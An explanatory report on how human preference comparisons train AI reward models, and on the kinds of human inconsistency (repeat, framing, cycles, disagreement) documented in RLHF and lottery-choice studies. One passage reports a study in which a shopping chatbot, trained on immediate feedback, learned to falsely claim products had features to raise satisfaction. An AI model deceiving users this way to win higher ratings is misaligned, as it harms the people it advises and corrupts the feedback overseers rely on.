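# Inconsistent human judgements and the reliability of preference data for training AI systems

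## How comparisons train AI systems, and four kinds of inconsistency

Preference data record which of two outputs a person liked better. AI developers collect them to teach a model things that nobody can write down as a rule, such as what makes one explanation clearer than another. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers tried it on simulated robots and video games before applying it to text, and the release of ChatGPT made it famous. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest version 29 November 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Then they collect human comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, which gives each output a single score. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that score well.

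People are not consistent judges, though. Someone who compares the same two answers twice may choose differently the second time, even if nothing has changed. They may also choose differently because the answers have swapped places on the screen. One person can prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Two people can also disagree because they want different things. All four kinds of inconsistency end up in the training data, where they look much the same.

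### One comparison, from the screen to the model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected its comparisons. A paid crowdworker chatted with a language model and saw two possible replies at each turn. The worker picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. The worker could also mark how strong the preference was, but the researchers left out comparisons at the weakest setting and counted all the others equally, whether the preference was mild or overwhelming. In *Lecture 8* of a course that goes with the textbook, Lambert notes that almost everyone still reduces such scales to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

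The record then goes to the reward model. This is a language model with a new final layer, which returns one number for a prompt and a reply. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects those numbers with choices:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies, and P(A over B) is the choice probability, the chance that a rater picks A. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. Suppose A scores 1 higher than B. Then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that raters will pick A about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

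Training uses the formula in reverse, to find scores that fit the raters' choices. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the reply the rater chose. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, and the less expected choice changes the scores more. If raters compared this pair a hundred times and chose A 73 times, the average loss would be lowest with A ahead by ln(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. If they chose A every time, a larger difference would always lower the loss, so the two scores would keep moving apart until something else in the training stopped them.

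The Bradley–Terry model depends on some inconsistency in raters' answers, because only the share of raters who choose the less popular reply shows how far apart the two replies are. When Bai and colleagues compared score differences with choices held back from training, the formula fitted very well for a reward model that covered only helpfulness and slightly less well for one that also covered harmlessness.

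The formula doesn't account for raters who slip on easy questions, because it predicts that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference grows. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, whatever the question. This caps any predicted choice probability at 95% and makes their training loss an early example of a robust one.

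In the last step, the reward model replaces the rater. The policy, here the language model, writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fitted the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to rankings on 33,000 prompts, then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. A rater's choice therefore affects many replies that the rater never saw. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) penalized the policy for differing too much from the starting model, partly because it might otherwise write text unlike anything the reward model had trained on.

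*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the need for a separate reward model. The method scores a reply by how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the starting model was, so the comparisons train the policy directly. It still uses the Bradley–Terry formula and so still depends on the labels.

### Why people compare, and where they still do

Asking people for scores would be simpler, but Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores". This was an impression from working with raters, and they did not report measuring it. They did test whether comparisons worked better than exact reward totals, but with a program that had access to the true reward in place of human raters. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the size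 of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither was reliably better.

Comparisons are also quick. The raters in those experiments watched two clips of one or two seconds each and usually answered within five seconds. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. Comparisons also suit text because a person can often tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either.

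As of 2026, developers have two alternatives to human comparisons. When a program can check the answer, as with a mathematical result or code that must pass tests, they reward correct answers directly. For other tasks, a second language model can compare the answers. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. Many open projects have stopped buying new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe from September, includes an RLHF stage but uses an existing reward model and takes only the prompts from a well-known human preference data set.

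Companies still use human labels, however. Lambert expects larger operations to start with AI feedback and later return to human labels, and reports that companies regard their human data as a major advantage over competitors. Outsiders do not know how much of each goes into the latest models. People also compare outputs to evaluate finished models. On the site Arena, visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. Arena reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within roughly eight months of starting to sell such tests to businesses.

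Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but much bias. This seems to understate the bias in human labels. Lambert's own chapter on preference data lists biases that human labels can carry into a model, including preferences for long answers and flattery.

### Four things that go by one name

According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), RLHF assumes that the person giving a label has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining people's answers recovers the true signal when they disagree. Inconsistency can arise at any of these points, and it takes at least four forms.

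One person may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Repeat agreement measures how often a rater gives the same answer both times. A person's answer may also depend on how the question is presented, such as which reply appears on the left. This is called a framing effect. A person's choices may also form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Finally, different people may disagree with each other, even if each of them answers consistently.

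Disagreement differs from the other kinds of inconsistency because it can occur without anyone making a mistake. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research on language data that attributes disagreement to ambiguous wording and differing values as well as to error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of one user who likes a detailed answer and another who finds the same answer too long. Averaging their judgements does not give a more accurate assessment of the answer.

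The four kinds of inconsistency can't be told apart in a training set with only one label per pair. For example, a training set might hold three replies to one prompt and three labels, A over B, B over C, and C over A. The first three columns below are the whole data set, and the last three are questions about A and C that nobody asked.

| What is really going on | A or B | B or C | A or C | Same rater, next week | Same rater, sides swapped | Another rater |
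|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change over time | A | B | C | A | C | C |
| Framing effect | A | B | C | C | A | C |
| Cycle | A | B | C | C | C | C |
| Disagreement | A | B | C | C | C | A |

In the first three rows, a single rater supplied all the labels. In the last row, a second rater supplied the third label, and "another rater" refers to the one who supplied the first two. The rows differ only in the columns that the data set lacks. For every row, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels alone gives three equal scores and a choice probability of one half for each pair. That result might be a fair summary of one rater who cannot decide, but it is a poor summary of two raters who each have clear preferences.

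Real data sets usually contain even less than this. At each turn of Anthropic's conversations, the worker compared only one pair of replies, and a cycle needs at least three. The InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine replies at once, which produced between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt, but a ranking cannot contain a cycle. A rater whose separate choices would have formed a cycle had to break it to submit a ranking. The absence of cycles from such data is therefore no evidence that people's preferences are free of them.

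A single label also doesn't show how much raters would disagree about a pair. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives two examples from the summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues, which include many votes for some pairs. Raters split eleven to eleven on one pair of summaries, and all chose the same summary in another. If each pair had received only one vote, both would have entered the training set as a clear win for one summary.

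### What agreement between raters measures

The most common measure of label quality reported in papers is how often two people choose the same output. The best-known figures date from 2020 to 2022. A later figure comes from *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following that collected four human labels for each pair of responses.

| Work | Who agreed with whom | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Raters with researchers | 77% |
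| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | Raters who supplied training data, with each other | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | Raters who supplied none, with each other | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues, helpful and harmless data | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
| *HREF*, following instructions | Each rater with the others | 67.0% |

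Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so these rates show less agreement than they appear to. They are also hard to compare. Stiennon and colleagues trained raters to agree with them, and the researchers then agreed with the raters slightly more often than with one another, though the margins of error overlap. Bai and colleagues chose not to select raters for agreement, and suspected that the 320 or so comparisons behind their figure were unrepresentative. In the InstructGPT project, raters who had passed a screening test agreed less often than those who had not taken one. Agreement also varies by task. In *HREF*, it ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven categories of instruction.

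None of these figures measures how consistent any one person is. The InstructGPT raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and two very different groups could produce that rate. In the first, 84% of raters firmly prefer one reply in every pair, 16% firmly prefer the other, and nobody wavers. Two raters drawn at random then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 0.73. In the second, all raters share the same taste, but each independently picks the reply they like less 16% of the time, which gives the same probability. If raters judged the same pair twice, they would repeat their choice 100% of the time in the first group and about 73% of the time in the second.

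If each answer is an independent draw from a rater's fixed tendencies, then raters on average agree with themselves at least as often as with each other, because differences in taste can only lower agreement between them. The rate at which raters agree with each other therefore sets a floor on their self-agreement, but it doesn't show how far above that floor they are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. They agreed only weakly with one another about overall similarity (0.37 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but when they rated the same pair again, in reverse order and after a long delay, no rating moved by more than one point. Staying within a point is a lenient test, and a similarity rating is not a preference. The evidence on actual preferences is less encouraging.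 In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of them.

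## Different answers to the same question at different times

Researchers have tested people's consistency by repeating questions since at least 1951, when Mosteller and Nogee published an experiment on choices between gambles. Gambles are useful because experimenters can pay people according to their choices, which gives them a reason to take each choice seriously. In 1969, Tversky showed people ten pairs of gambles twenty times each, with other questions in between, and many gave different answers to the same pair. Hey and Orme also found inconsistent choices in 1994. According to Agranov and Ortoleva's overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), almost everyone in such experiments switches answers at least once, and most people switch often.

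In more recent experiments, people reversed between about one in ten and one in four of their choices. Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, asked the same questions in five rounds, and people repeated 89.8% of their choices from one round to the next, according to Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*. The 2024 study used similar gambles but compared every round with every other. Its 155 participants made the same choice 80.7% of the time across four rounds in one session. In a second experiment, 28 people faced a more varied set of 72 pairs twelve times, over three days within a week, and made the same choice 76.0% of the time.

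Spicer and colleagues also tested whether the order of the questions caused the inconsistency. Experimenters usually shuffle the questions between rounds, and a gamble might look better after a poor one than after a good one. But people were no more consistent when the questions were repeated in the same order.

### Repeats that nobody could miss

Most of these experiments spread out the repeated questions without warning participants. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015; published in a journal in 2017) added a version in which participants knew exactly what repeats to expect.

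Eighty students chose between two lotteries in each of ten questions. Each lottery paid one of four amounts, depending on the roll of a four-sided die. In three questions, one lottery was better whatever a person's attitude to risk. Three "easy" questions had a clear favourite, such as a lottery paying 23, 23, 30 or 30 tokens over one paying 5, 5, 5 or 31. In the four "hard" questions, neither lottery was a clear favourite. For example, one question paired an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens with a safer lottery paying 32, 45, 45 or 56. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar, and students were paid for one randomly chosen round.

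When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, after the experimenters had told them about the repetition, and 71% still gave varying answers.

These figures count people who changed their answer to at least one question, so they are much higher than the share of answers that changed. On one hard question, between 39% and 51% of students varied their answers when the repeats were far apart, and between 33% and 48% did when the repeats came in a row. On each of the other questions, no more than 6% did.

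Carelessness can't explain that difference. If everyone slipped at the same rate e, a person's three answers to a question would fail to match with probability 3e(1 − e). Reaching 45% would take a slip rate of about 18%, while 6% would take only 2%. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to a slip rate of 5% and would make 14% of people vary on each question, however obvious. That is too high for these students, although raters who watch clips of robots may be less careful.

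Several other results suggest that many students switched on purpose. In one round of each question, they could pay a token to have a simulated coin flip decide their answer, and 29% did so at least once. Of the 52 students who varied their answers in the announced repeats and whose explanations the researchers could classify, 41 said they did so deliberately, mostly to hedge or to spread the risk. Students also answered hard questions quickly, taking a median of 7 seconds on the first of the three repeats and 2 seconds on the others, which is about as long as it takes to move the mouse.

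The pattern also appeared with larger gambles and in other kinds of choices. In follow-up experiments, students were told in advance that there would be three repeats. Half of the 26 students who faced stakes ten times higher changed their answers between repeats, as did 34% of the 47 who chose between earlier and later payments and 42% of the 57 who divided money between themselves and others.

### Why people might switch

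Apart from slips, there are three main explanations. One is that tastes change with mood or circumstances, so a person who feels bold today picks the risky lottery but picks the safe one tomorrow, and each choice is correct at the time.

Another is that people have stable tastes but work out their answers from noisy impressions. In the drift diffusion model, which comes from psychology, a person choosing between A and B keeps a running total of evidence:

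X(t) = X(t−1) + α(u(A) − u(B)) + ε(t)

Here u(A) and u(B) are the values of the options, α sets how strongly the difference between them affects each step, and ε(t) is random noise with a variance of one. The person picks A when the total reaches a threshold b, and B when it reaches −b. If the steps are small and frequent, the chance of picking A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2bα(u(A) − u(B)))). This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with each score equal to 2bα times the option's value. A rater who decides this way would therefore show the kind of inconsistency assumed in reward modelling. A rater who waits for more evidence, and so has a larger b, will seem to have stronger preferences than a hastier one with the same tastes.

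The remaining explanation is that people want a mixture. Because only one round counted for payment, a student who chose each lottery some of the time was in effect letting chance pick between them. Standard expected utility theory gives no reason to prefer this. But a student who isn't sure how cautious to be might judge every prospect by the most pessimistic of several attitudes to risk. If one lottery seems bad under one attitude and the other seems bad under another, a mixture may seem tolerable under both.

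| Explanation | Switching when repeats are far apart | Switching when repeats come in a row | Paying for a coin toss | Questions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips at a fixed rate | Yes | Yes | No | All equally |
| Changing tastes | Yes | No, if the mood lasts | No | Those where the answer depends on taste |
| Noisy build-up of evidence | Yes | No, if people don't think again | Possible | Those with options close in value |
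| Deliberate mixing | Yes | Yes | Possible | Those where a mixture beats both options |

By this reasoning, Agranov and Ortoleva classed 61% of their students as deliberate mixers, because they switched answers both when the repeats were far apart and when they came in a row. Another 23% switched only when the repeats were far apart, as changing tastes or noisy evidence would produce, and 6% never switched. The reasoning is weakest in the table's two "if" clauses. People could switch between back-to-back repeats without meaning to if their feelings fluctuate from second to second, or if they consult their memory afresh each time. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data can't rule out tastes that change this fast.

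### Close calls instead of hedging

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* that most inconsistency has a simpler source, which is that people are less consistent the closer they are to being indifferent. Agranov and Ortoleva had rejected this explanation because differences in value explained little once they had sorted the questions into hard and easy. But the sorting had already captured those differences, since the average payoffs differed by at least 15 tokens in every easy question and by at most 7.25 in every hard one.

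Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked 103 students in Zurich to choose between lotteries in 37 pairs, 30 of them new, and showed them each pair four times. The students varied their answers on 50% of the hard pairs, 16% of the new ones and 1.5% of the easy ones. The researchers estimated each student's attitude to risk from separate questions, and found that students were more consistent when the two lotteries in a pair differed more in value to them.

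They then tested whether the inconsistency was deliberate. For each pair, students chose an urn with four balls, each of which stood for one of the two lotteries. An urn could match any split of four earlier choices, such as three to one. Students chose a mixed urn 945 times, and it matched their earlier choices in only 15% of those cases.

The test is stricter than it looks, since someone who wants an even mixture and tosses a mental coin each time will get exactly two of each answer only 37.5% of the time. Across all 945 urns, tossing a mental coin in this way would produce a match about 41% of the time, and the actual rate is still far below that. When students wanted a mixed urn, they had earlier given the same answer all four times in 61% of cases, compared with the 25% that mental coin tossing would produce.

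The two behaviours are somewhat connected, though. Students chose a mixed urn for 51% of the pairs on which they had varied their answers, and for 19% of the pairs on which they hadn't. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues think closeness could explain this as well, because people who are nearly indifferent are more likely both to vary their answers and to accept a random choice. A further experiment with 221 people suggests that few of them strongly want randomness. They let a coin decide 12% of the time when it was free and 4.5% of the time when it cost something, but when no coin was available they varied their answers on 32% of the pairs.

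The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that people sometimes randomise on purpose when the opportunity is obvious, as with the announced repeats. Their own experiments did not include announced repeats. In their 2022 overview, Agranov and Ortoleva describe the desire to randomise as one cause alongside changing tastes and mistakes. For preference data, the closeness of the options is probably the more useful explanation. Raters seldom know that a question will be repeated, and they don't receive one of the replies at random, so they have less reason to hedge.

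However, people sometimes choose consistently even when two options are close in value. In one of Agranov and Ortoleva's questions, one lottery always paid 17 tokens and the other paid 17 or 18. The average payoffs differed by only half a token, yet just 6% of students varied their answers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that such pairs are a problem for any model that adds random noise to the value of each option. The Bradley–Terry model has this problem too. Suppose two replies are identical except that one contains a spelling mistake. Both would beat some third reply about equally often, so they should have nearly equal scores. The formula would then predict a nearly even split between the two, but almost everyone would choose the one without the mistake.

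### Practice makes people steadier

People tend to become more consistent as they repeat a task. Hey found that the noise faded for some people but stayed high for others. Spicer and colleagues saw agreement rise with experience in both of their experiments, even though participants never learned how their gambles turned out.

But their participants did not choose better gambles. In the first experiment, they became less likely to choose the gamble with the higher average payoff and more likely to choose the one with the smaller chance of the worst outcome. In the second, their preference for higher average payoffs didn't change reliably, but they increasingly picked the gamble whose worst outcome was less bad. They seem to have settled on a simple rule and applied it more and more consistently.

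Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, report a more encouraging version of the same trend. They asked 308 people to choose from fifteen sets of two to four lotteries, five times each and without feedback. In the last round, 57.5% of people made choices that fitted a single ranking of the lotteries, nearly twice as many as in the first. About a quarter were consistent across all five rounds, allowing for indifference. Roughly half of these people treated at least two lotteries as equally good, so they could switch between them without contradiction.

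A choice can fit a stable ranking and still be poor. For example, a rater who has learned to always pick the longer reply would have excellent repeat agreement. Developers should therefore be careful about treating a rise in repeat agreement as a sign that their raters' judgement has improved.

### What 68% repeat agreement can mean

The evidence on lotteries may not apply to judgements of text, for which there is much less data. The 68% repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came from 75 comparisons between AI answers to questions from people's own chat histories. In each comparison, the model had received stored facts about the person for only one of the two answers.

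Participants were more consistent when their original preference was strong. When they had first called an answer "much better", they favoured it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore trained and tested their reward model only on strong preferences. This left 291 of the 673 pairs on which people had expressed a preference.

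The difference of 15 percentage points is in the direction that the lottery experiments would predict, but the sample is too small to confirm it. The margin of error is about 22 points either way, even if the 75 comparisons are treated as independent. Because the weaker preferences were dropped, the model's accuracy of 72.8% applies only to the clearer cases. Some of the 24 failures to agree may not have been reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same".

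If ties are ignored, very different raters could give the same answer 68% of the time when asked a question twice. One rater might favour one answer in every pair and choose it with probability 0.8. Two independent choices then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Another rater might have a fixed preference in 36% of pairs and toss a coin for the other 64%, which gives 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. A researcher who asked often enough would find the first rater's favourite in every pair, but the second rater has no favourite in most pairs.

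Surprisingly, asking a third time wouldn't separate the two. All three answers would agree 52% of the time in both cases. For a choice probability p, two answers agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p) and three with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p), so the first figure already determines the second, even as an average over many pairs. A fourth answer does make a difference:

| Four answers to the same pair | Probability 0.8 in every pair | 36% fixed, 64% coin tosses |
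|---|---|---|
| All the same | 41% | 44% |
| Three to one | 44% | 32% |
| Two to two | 15% | 24% |

With 300 pairs, a researcher would expect about 46 even splits in the first case and 72 in the second. The lottery data from Zurich already contain four answers per pair. Those students agreed with themselves about 90% of the time, and 5.4% of their sets of answers split evenly. That share would have been 1.6% if they had been equally sure about every pair, and 7.7% if their answers had been a mixture of fixed answers and coin tosses. The observed share is somewhat closer to the figure for the mixture.

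This also limits how accurate a reward model can be, though the limit can be higher than the rate at which people repeat their own answers. The memory study reports that its model's 72.8% accuracy approaches the 73.9% repeat agreement on strong preferences. If people had a fixed answer for some pairs and chose at random for the rest, 73.9% would be the highest accuracy a model could expect. But if they were equally sure about every pair, 73.9% agreement would imply that they chose their favourite about 85% of the time, and a model that always predicted the favourite would be right equally often.

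### Lasting changes and later knowledge

Some changes of answer are fluctuations, and others are lasting changes of mind. Researchers could tell these apart by asking the same question three times, well spaced, and counting how often people who switch return to their first answer. If each answer is an independent draw, the third will match the first half the time on average across switches in both directions, whatever the probability of choosing each option. If people have really changed their minds, the third answer will match the second.

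The data of Spicer and colleagues show some signs of lasting change. Agreement between answers to the same question fell as the repeats moved further apart, which shouldn't happen if every answer is an independent draw. A night between sessions made no further difference, so the change seems to have come from working through the questions rather than from the passage of time. When preferences shift like this, the average of old and new labels may not describe the person at either time, and it would be better to give the old labels less weight in training.

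People also revise their judgement of advice when they learn what happened after it was followed. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with a chatbot that gave shopping advice. The chatbot could see the details of three products, while a simulated customer had to rely on what the chatbot said. In one version of the training, an evaluator compared conversations as soon as they ended. In the other, the evaluator first learned something about how the purchase had turned out, such as whether the product met the customer's needs.

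When the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose during training while their actual results got worse, until on average they would have been better off buying nothing. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two of the products had it, although none did. The chatbot trained on later judgements told the customer the truth, and satisfaction and results both improved during its training. The two chatbots differed because an immediate judgement depends on the evaluator's expectations, which a chatbot can raise by exaggerating.

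A language model played the evaluator and supplied the training labels, so the experiment shows one way immediate feedback can go wrong but doesn't measure how often people revise their judgements. Liang and colleagues also report that human participants in an online study got better results from the chatbot that had learned from later judgements, and were more satisfied with it. A test of repeat agreement would not necessarily catch this kind of error, because someone who believes a false claim about a television will probably still believe it three days later unless they have bought the television in the meantime.

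## Different answers when the same question is put differently

People also change their answers when only the form of the question changes. A rater with stable preferences would pick the same option under any description with the same meaning, which psychologists call description invariance. The rater would also show the same preference under any method of asking, such as choosing between two options, scoring each one or naming a price, which they call procedure invariance. People fail both requirements, often in a predictable direction, so repeating a question in the same form doesn't average the effect away.

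### The same options in other words

The best-known failure of the first requirement is reported in Tversky and Kahneman's *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). They asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose A. Another 155 people read about the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under A, 400 people would die. Under B, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of the second group chose A.

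If the two groups were alike, at least half of these people would have answered differently under the other wording, since 72 minus 22 is 50. In a pooled data set, program A would win only if more than 56% of the people had read the version about saving lives. The two descriptions may not match exactly, because "200 people will be saved" might mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" might mean at least 400. But few people would expect such a small ambiguity to reverse a large majority.

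Descriptions of an AI model can affect people's opinions of it in a similar way. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six language models after reading a page about the model's abilities. The page was accurate for a third of them, while the others read about a stronger or weaker model from the same family. Before using the model, people who had read about a stronger one rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 for those who had read about a weaker one. The gap narrowed but didn't close after they used the model to generate an image, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms.

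Better models can't explain the remaining gap. Nobody can oversell the strongest model or undersell the weakest, so the people with inflated expectations were, on average, using weaker models. The quality of their work depended on the model's true ability, with no detectable effect from the description.

These were general impressions of a single model, though, and a rater comparing two replies has a narrower task. Morabito and colleagues argue that expectations also affect the preference data behind public leaderboards. On a site such as Arena, where the models are anonymous, that could happen only if visitors recognised a model from its answers.

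The order in which two replies appear is also part of how a question is put. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs of replies from the data of Bai and colleagues. The students preferred the first reply 43% of the time and the second 37%, and had no preference in the other 20%. They probably chose the first reply more often because the first replies were better. When they scored every reply on its own, they gave the top score to 23% of the first replies and 16% of the second. Order could still have had a small effect, which these results can't rule out because the students didn't compare the same pairs in reverse order.

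In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to compare each pair of replies twice, once in each order, and recorded a tie if its choice flipped. Ties made up 47% of the results, so the order decided the answer in at most 47% of comparisons. Showing replies in random order stops such a bias from favouring one model over another, but it doesn't make any single label more accurate.

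### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The second requirement fails even when people choose between simple gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. Each pair had a fairly safe bet, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each of six pairs. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

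The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they asked a higher price for the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they asked a higher price for the safe bet only 6% of the time. They reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so the reversals were not just close calls. In a further experiment, 14 students played for real money, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they committed themselves. They still reversed their preference in 56% of the cases where they chose the safe bet, compared with 11% where they chose the long shot.

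Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. This inflates the price of the long shot, which has the bigger prize. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In the first experiment, the students' prices for the long shots were on average $3.56 above the average payoff, while their prices for the safe bets were 7 cents below it.

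### How much of this is noise?

People give varying answers even to identical questions, so some reversals would occur by chance. Whether chance could produce such a lopsided pattern depends on what the errors are like. Suppose a share p of people truly prefer the safe bet, and that everyone picks the wrong bet with probability r. The share who choose the safe bet is then

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r

If r is below one half and p is above one half, this share is also above one half. The same holds for prices if everyone prices the wrong bet higher with some other probability s below one half. Errors of this kind can shrink a majority but can't overturn it, so they can't explain a group in which most people choose the safe bet and most also price the long shot higher.

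However, errors in prices may favour one bet over the other. In *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, Braga considers someone who prices each bet at random between zero and its top prize. If the safe bet can pay £8 and the long shot £32, the long shot will get the higher price with probability 1 − 8/(2 × 32), or 87.5%, simply because its price can go higher. Braga also shows that randomly varying tastes could produce the lopsided pattern, but only if they vary in ways that are hard to justify.

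Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, estimated what bets were worth to people without asking for a price. They used a safe bet, with an 80% chance of £12, and a long shot, with a 25% chance of £50. They had 184 people choose repeatedly between each bet and various sure amounts of money. If someone took a bet about half the time when the alternative was £7, the bet was worth about £7 to them. People also chose directly between the two bets eight times. Using the values inferred from choices against sure amounts, only 13 people showed a reversal, 12 of them in the usual direction. When the same people set values directly by moving a slider, 117 reversed in the usual direction and one in the other.

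People used the slider consistently rather than at random, since those who put a high value on one long shot also put a high value on another (the rank correlation was 0.92). But 85 people valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, and still chose the safe bet all eight times. People's choices were mostly consistent with one another, as were their valuations, but the choices did not match the valuations. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say whether choices or valuations show what people truly prefer.

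Chance plays a larger part in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, by Collins and James (2015). They asked 60 people for prices in the usual way, but also gave them cash and asked what chance of winning would make a given prize worth swapping it for. Reversals in either direction fell from 48% of cases with money answers to 27% with probability answers. The researchers then fitted a model of random choice to each person's answers:

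| Type of answer | Reversals | Predicted from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Money, usual direction | 45% | 21% |
| Money, opposite direction | 3% | 20% |
| Probability, both directions | 27% | 33% |

Random choice roughly accounts for the reversals that remain when people answer in probabilities. It doesn't account for the reversals when people answer in amounts of money, mainly because it predicts equal numbers of reversals in both directions. The probability answers are a weaker test of this explanation, since each pair of bets could show a reversal in only one direction.

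Both studies therefore trace the lopsided pattern to the task of naming an amount of money. Collins and James also warn that finding two methods that agree may not fix the problem. Their participants' choices agreed better with answers given in probabilities than with answers given in money, but participants also valued a worse lottery above a better one more often when answering in probabilities.

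### Scores and comparisons of AI replies

Developers who collect labels face a similar decision, because a rater can either score each reply or compare two. To see whether it matters, Bansal and colleagues collected human judgements of 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small open language model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored single replies from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the pairs. A score of 5 for one reply and 4 for the other counted as a preference for the first. The preferences derived from scores differed from the direct comparisons 59.4% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for humans, but according to its tables that is the figure for GPT-3.5.)

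Most of the disagreement between scores and side-by-side comparisons comes from ties. In 45.0% of cases, one method produced a tie and the other a preference. The methods favoured opposite replies in only 14.2%. Ties are common with scores because there are only seven possible scores and the workers gave many replies a 7. Someone who gives two replies the same score may still prefer one when they see them side by side.

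Different workers did the two tasks, so the figure also includes ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement among the workers who compared pairs at 62.7%, giving half a point when only one side called a tie. Under the same rule, agreement between scores and comparisons is 63.1%. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the first compares one worker with the majority of three others, but they suggest that much of the apparent conflict between methods would have occurred even if the method had stayed the same.

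Dsouza and Kovatchev avoided this problem by giving both tasks to the same students, at different times and with the pairs reshuffled. The scores ran from 1 to 5.

| What is compared | Same answer | A tie on one side only | Opposite answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and comparisons, different people (Bansal and colleagues) | 40.6% | 45.0% | 14.2% |
| Scores and comparisons, same student (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 60% | 28% | 12% |
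| Comparisons by two students (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Scores by two students (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 54% | 32% | 14% |

Students who switched methods matched their own earlier answers about as often as two students matched each other on the same comparison, but they contradicted themselves less often than two students contradicted each other. Some of those contradictions would probably have occurred even if the method had stayed the same. The students never did the same task twice, so there is no direct measure of how many, but in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* people repeated only 68% of their preferences without any change of method.

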